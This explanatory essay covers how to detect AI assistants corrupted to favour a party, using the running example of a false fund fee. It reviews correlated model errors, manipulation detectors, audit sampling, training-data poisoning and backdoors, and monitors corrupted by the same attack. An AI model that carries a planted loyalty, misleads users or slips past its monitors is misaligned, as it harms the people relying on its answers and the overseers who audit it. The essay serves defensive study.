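*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer choices, the figures were 42% and 13%. These figures don't measure how often the second model errs when the first does. If the second model were wrong on 20% of the questions the first got wrong, and chose the same wrong answer in 60% of those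 cases, it would repeat only 12% of the first one's errors.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. So as assistants improve, a second opinion from another assistant may become less independent.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If both have error rate *p* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the rate is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), which is close to *ρp* when errors are rare. In tests of 15 models, the correlation between their written verdicts was about 0.25. At an error rate of one in 1,000, that would mean about 2.5 shared errors in 10,000 answers, or 250 times the rate if their errors were independent. But the tested models were wrong far more often than that, so the correlation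 might differ for a near-perfect assistant.

Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation but barely changed how often both models accepted the same false claim. That rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% under one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% under another. The accuracy of each model mattered more than whether the two came from different families.

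Adding more models doesn't help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ*, the judges are worth *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be wrong together. People often disagree about these sentences too, so the problem may be smaller for questions with clear answers, such as the size of a fee.

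In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found shared failures on questions with clear answers as well. All 67 models in one test failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, compared with the roughly 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Seventeen problems is a small number, and the models didn't necessarily give the same wrong answers, but the result suggests that checking models in pairs can understate how often a whole group fails together.

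These studies all measure ordinary errors, which models probably share because they learn from similar text and find similar questions hard. Corruption could be much less correlated across models. If one company sells favourable treatment to a fund manager, that deal would not cause a rival's assistant to repeat the false fee. Banerjee and Aarne therefore suggest that governments buy AI from several developers, so that employees can use one system to check another.

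Corruption could also be much more correlated between the two assistants. If the fund manager plants the false fee on a web page that both assistants read, the second will probably repeat it. The treasurer can avoid this by giving the second assistant the contract and asking it to find the exit fee. She would learn less by asking which firm it recommends, because two honest assistants could reasonably recommend different firms.

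Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. They ask a model about two opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If the model accepts both, it must be wrong about one. The treasurer could ask whether the exit fee is above 3% and then, in a new conversation, whether it is 3% or below. Contradictory answers would expose a careless error, but an assistant that always says the fee is 1% would pass.

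### Software that looks for manipulation

Other programs read conversations for signs that an assistant is steering the user. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025), a hackathon project, tested such programs. AI models played both users and assistants in eight kinds of decision, including financial choices and whether to report wrongdoing at work. Some assistants had instructions to lead the user towards a poor choice. Detectors that gave a yes-or-no answer almost never flagged an honest assistant, but they missed 73% of the manipulative ones on average.

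When the detectors instead gave a score from 0 to 10 and the researchers set the threshold at 2, the share of missed manipulators fell to 20%. Such a low threshold would normally produce more false accusations. The researchers also chose this threshold because it worked best on these conversations, so it may do worse on others.

Detection was most accurate for financial decisions. Pi and colleagues attribute this to obvious signs such as pressure and misleading claims about investments, but the treasurer's assistant could give a false fee without applying pressure. Assistants that planned their approach in advance also got lower manipulation scores and persuaded the simulated users more often.

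Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, ran a larger test with ten kinds of manipulation, such as hidden advertising and invented consensus. Half of the answers contained manipulation, which the researchers deliberately made obvious. They asked other AI models to flag it without telling them which kind to look for. The last two columns below show how many flags would be correct if manipulation were rarer, calculated from their results with Bayes' rule.

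| Judge | Manipulation missed | Honest answers flagged | Correct flags if 1% of answers are manipulative | Correct flags if 1 in 100,000 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 52% | 3% | 14% | 1 in 6,300 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 27% | 10% | 7% | 1 in 14,000 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 2% | 66% | 1.5% | 1 in 67,000 |

If GPT-5.4 judged ten million answers a day, it would raise about a million false alarms. Telling it which kind of manipulation to look for cut its misses to 18% but barely changed its false alarms. GPT-5.4 also wasn't clearly better than the older GPT-4.1, which missed less manipulation but raised more false alarms. Srivastav and colleagues expect detectors to do worse in real use, where manipulation may be subtle and spread over a long conversation.

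A weak detector of manipulation could still be useful if someone counts its flags by which firm benefits. False alarms should mostly be spread across many firms, while correct flags would cluster around whoever is behind the manipulation. An auditor could start by investigating any cluster, but a cluster wouldn't prove manipulation, because a popular firm will also attract more false alarms.

### Auditing old answers

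An audit comes too late for a contract already signed, but it can still protect the next customer. It also raises the attacker's risk of exposure, which deters cheating in the inspection game. Auditors have time to fetch original documents, while the treasurer often does not.

How auditors choose which answers to check matters a great deal. Suppose an assistant gives ten million answers in a day, including 1,000 to charities about investing their reserves, and a fund manager has corrupted 100 of those 1,000. The auditors can check 500 answers against original documents.

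| Where auditors look | Answers in that group | Corrupted answers they should expect to find | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 10 million | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| Answers with a lot of money at stake | 100,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| Answers about charity reserves | 1,000 | 50 | Almost 100% |

Random sampling is nearly useless for detecting rare manipulation. If 500 randomly chosen answers contain no errors, the 3/*n* rule still allows an error rate of up to 0.6% at 95% confidence. But an attacker can't predict a random sample, and can easily stay below a known stakes threshold, so it makes sense to use most checks on high-stakes answers and a few on a random sample of the rest.

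Auditors can also group answers by whom they favour. They don't have to guess who is responsible, because they can start with firms that the assistant recommends more often than their fees or results seem to justify. Grouping helps to separate corruption from ordinary error. A single understated fee could be an honest mistake, but if honest mistakes about a firm's fees are equally likely to help or hurt it, ten that all help it would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 times.

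Comparing the answers that different users receive can reveal targeting that no single user could see. The treasurer sees only her own answers, so she can't tell whether the assistant gives everyone else the correct fee. An auditor can ask the same question about a contract while posing in turn as a charity, a company and a private investor. The fee shouldn't depend on who asks, so any consistent difference needs an explanation.

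Recommendations are harder to compare because good advice depends on the person. Suppose an assistant recommends a firm to 50% of charities and 30% of otherwise similar customers. Auditors would need about 93 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. They would then have to find out whether charities had a legitimate reason to prefer the firm.

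The comparison must also include the condition that activates the corruption. Lamerton and Roger confirmed one model's loyalty to a politician by substituting other names. However, when their auditing agent knew the politician's name but not the kind of conversation that activated the loyalty, changing the name made no meaningful difference. If the attacker had targeted only one charity, comparison would also fail unless the auditor happened to pose as that charity.

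### Guarding the model

Developers can try to prevent corruption instead of looking for it in answers. One tool is a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, changes the code. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers regularly compare the hash of the model in use with the hash of the version they approved. The comparison would reveal whether someone had swapped in a tampered copy, but it can't show that the approved version was clean. It also doesn't work during training, because the weights keep changing.

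They also recommend keeping tamper-proof records of changes and requiring several people to approve any change to the training data or release of a new model. Such rules work best when software enforces them. In May 2025, someone bypassed xAI's review process to change Grok's instructions. Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of these measures slow developers down, which discourages companies from adopting them.

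Training data is harder to protect because so much of it comes from the public web. Developers can record where each piece came from and filter out suspicious text, but Banerjee and Aarne calculate that even an excellent filter could let through enough poisoned text to create a backdoor. Souly and colleagues created one with 250 documents, which contained about 287,000 tokens, or pieces of words. If a filter removed 99.9% of the poisoned text, an attacker would have to plant 1,000 times as much, which would still be only about 0.0003% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens.

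The filter would still make the attack much harder, since the attacker would have to plant 250,000 documents instead of 250. But the calculation assumes that the filter misses poisoned documents at random, and an attacker who knew how the filter worked could write text to get past it. Banerjee and Aarne cite one attack that got past an AI judge even though the judge had a full description of the method.

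Lamerton and Roger tested data inspection by having an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate random samples of 100 training conversations for how concerning they were. These were the results for the conversations that got the highest rating:

| Poison in the training data | Top-rated conversations that contained poison |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 1 of 3 |

The counts are tiny, but even one in three would be a good result, because an investigator would have to read only about three conversations to find the poison. However, these examples stood out because they encouraged extreme acts such as political violence, and they were also common. If poison made up only 0.00016% of the data, as in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, a random sample of 100 documents would almost certainly contain none.

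In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), an AI auditor checked 1% of the records from a model's training, and only one of its 22 flags was correct. The bad behaviour looked like legitimate use of a software tool, whereas standard safety filters screen for things like toxic language.

Developers can also examine a model's internal activity. Anthropic used simple detectors this way to identify sleeper agents that were about to misbehave. Gorbett and colleagues used similar detectors to judge whether claims were true. Two models both accepted a false claim in 13% of their written answers, while the detectors reading their internal activity both did so 9% of the time. The detectors shared fewer errors because they were more accurate, but their errors were just as correlated as those in the written answers. The researchers also trained a detector to find these shared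 errors. It ranked a shared error above a correct claim 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only about 65% on new kinds.

Such a detector might catch an assistant that has access to the 5% figure but writes 1%. It would probably miss one that had learned the 1% figure from planted text, because nothing in the model would mark that figure as false.

An attacker may also be able to corrupt the monitor. If a developer builds the monitor from the same base model as the assistant, or trains both on the same text, one attack could affect both, and the monitor might then approve the answers it was supposed to stop. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model can pass a hidden loyalty to its successors through text it writes for their training. One version of this uses text that looks harmless, and it works only between models built from the same base. A monitor from another developer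 is therefore safer, although using one may mean sharing users' conversations with that company.

### What users, organisations and developers can do

| | Checks available to them | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| User | Give a second assistant the original document; repeat a question with the firms' names swapped | Other users' answers, training data and weights |
| Organisation | Buy from two developers; have software compare key figures with contracts; keep and audit employees' answers | Training data, usually the weights, and enough answers to find rare corruption |
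| Developer | Compare answers across users; inspect training data and internal activity; control changes to the model | Independence, if the developer or its staff are responsible |

An organisation is limited mainly by the number of answers it has to check. If 100 employees each ask 30 questions a day and someone corrupts one answer in 100,000, the organisation will receive a corrupted answer about once a month. Randomly auditing 1% of answers would find one about every nine years. The organisation would do much better to have a program compare every important figure in an answer with the original document, because it wouldn't need to estimate how common corruption is.

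The developer has by far the most information, but it could also be the one selling favourable treatment. Outsiders can send an assistant matched questions without the developer's help, as CrowdStrike did with DeepSeek-R1. But they need the developer's permission to inspect the weights, the training data or real users' conversations for most leading assistants.
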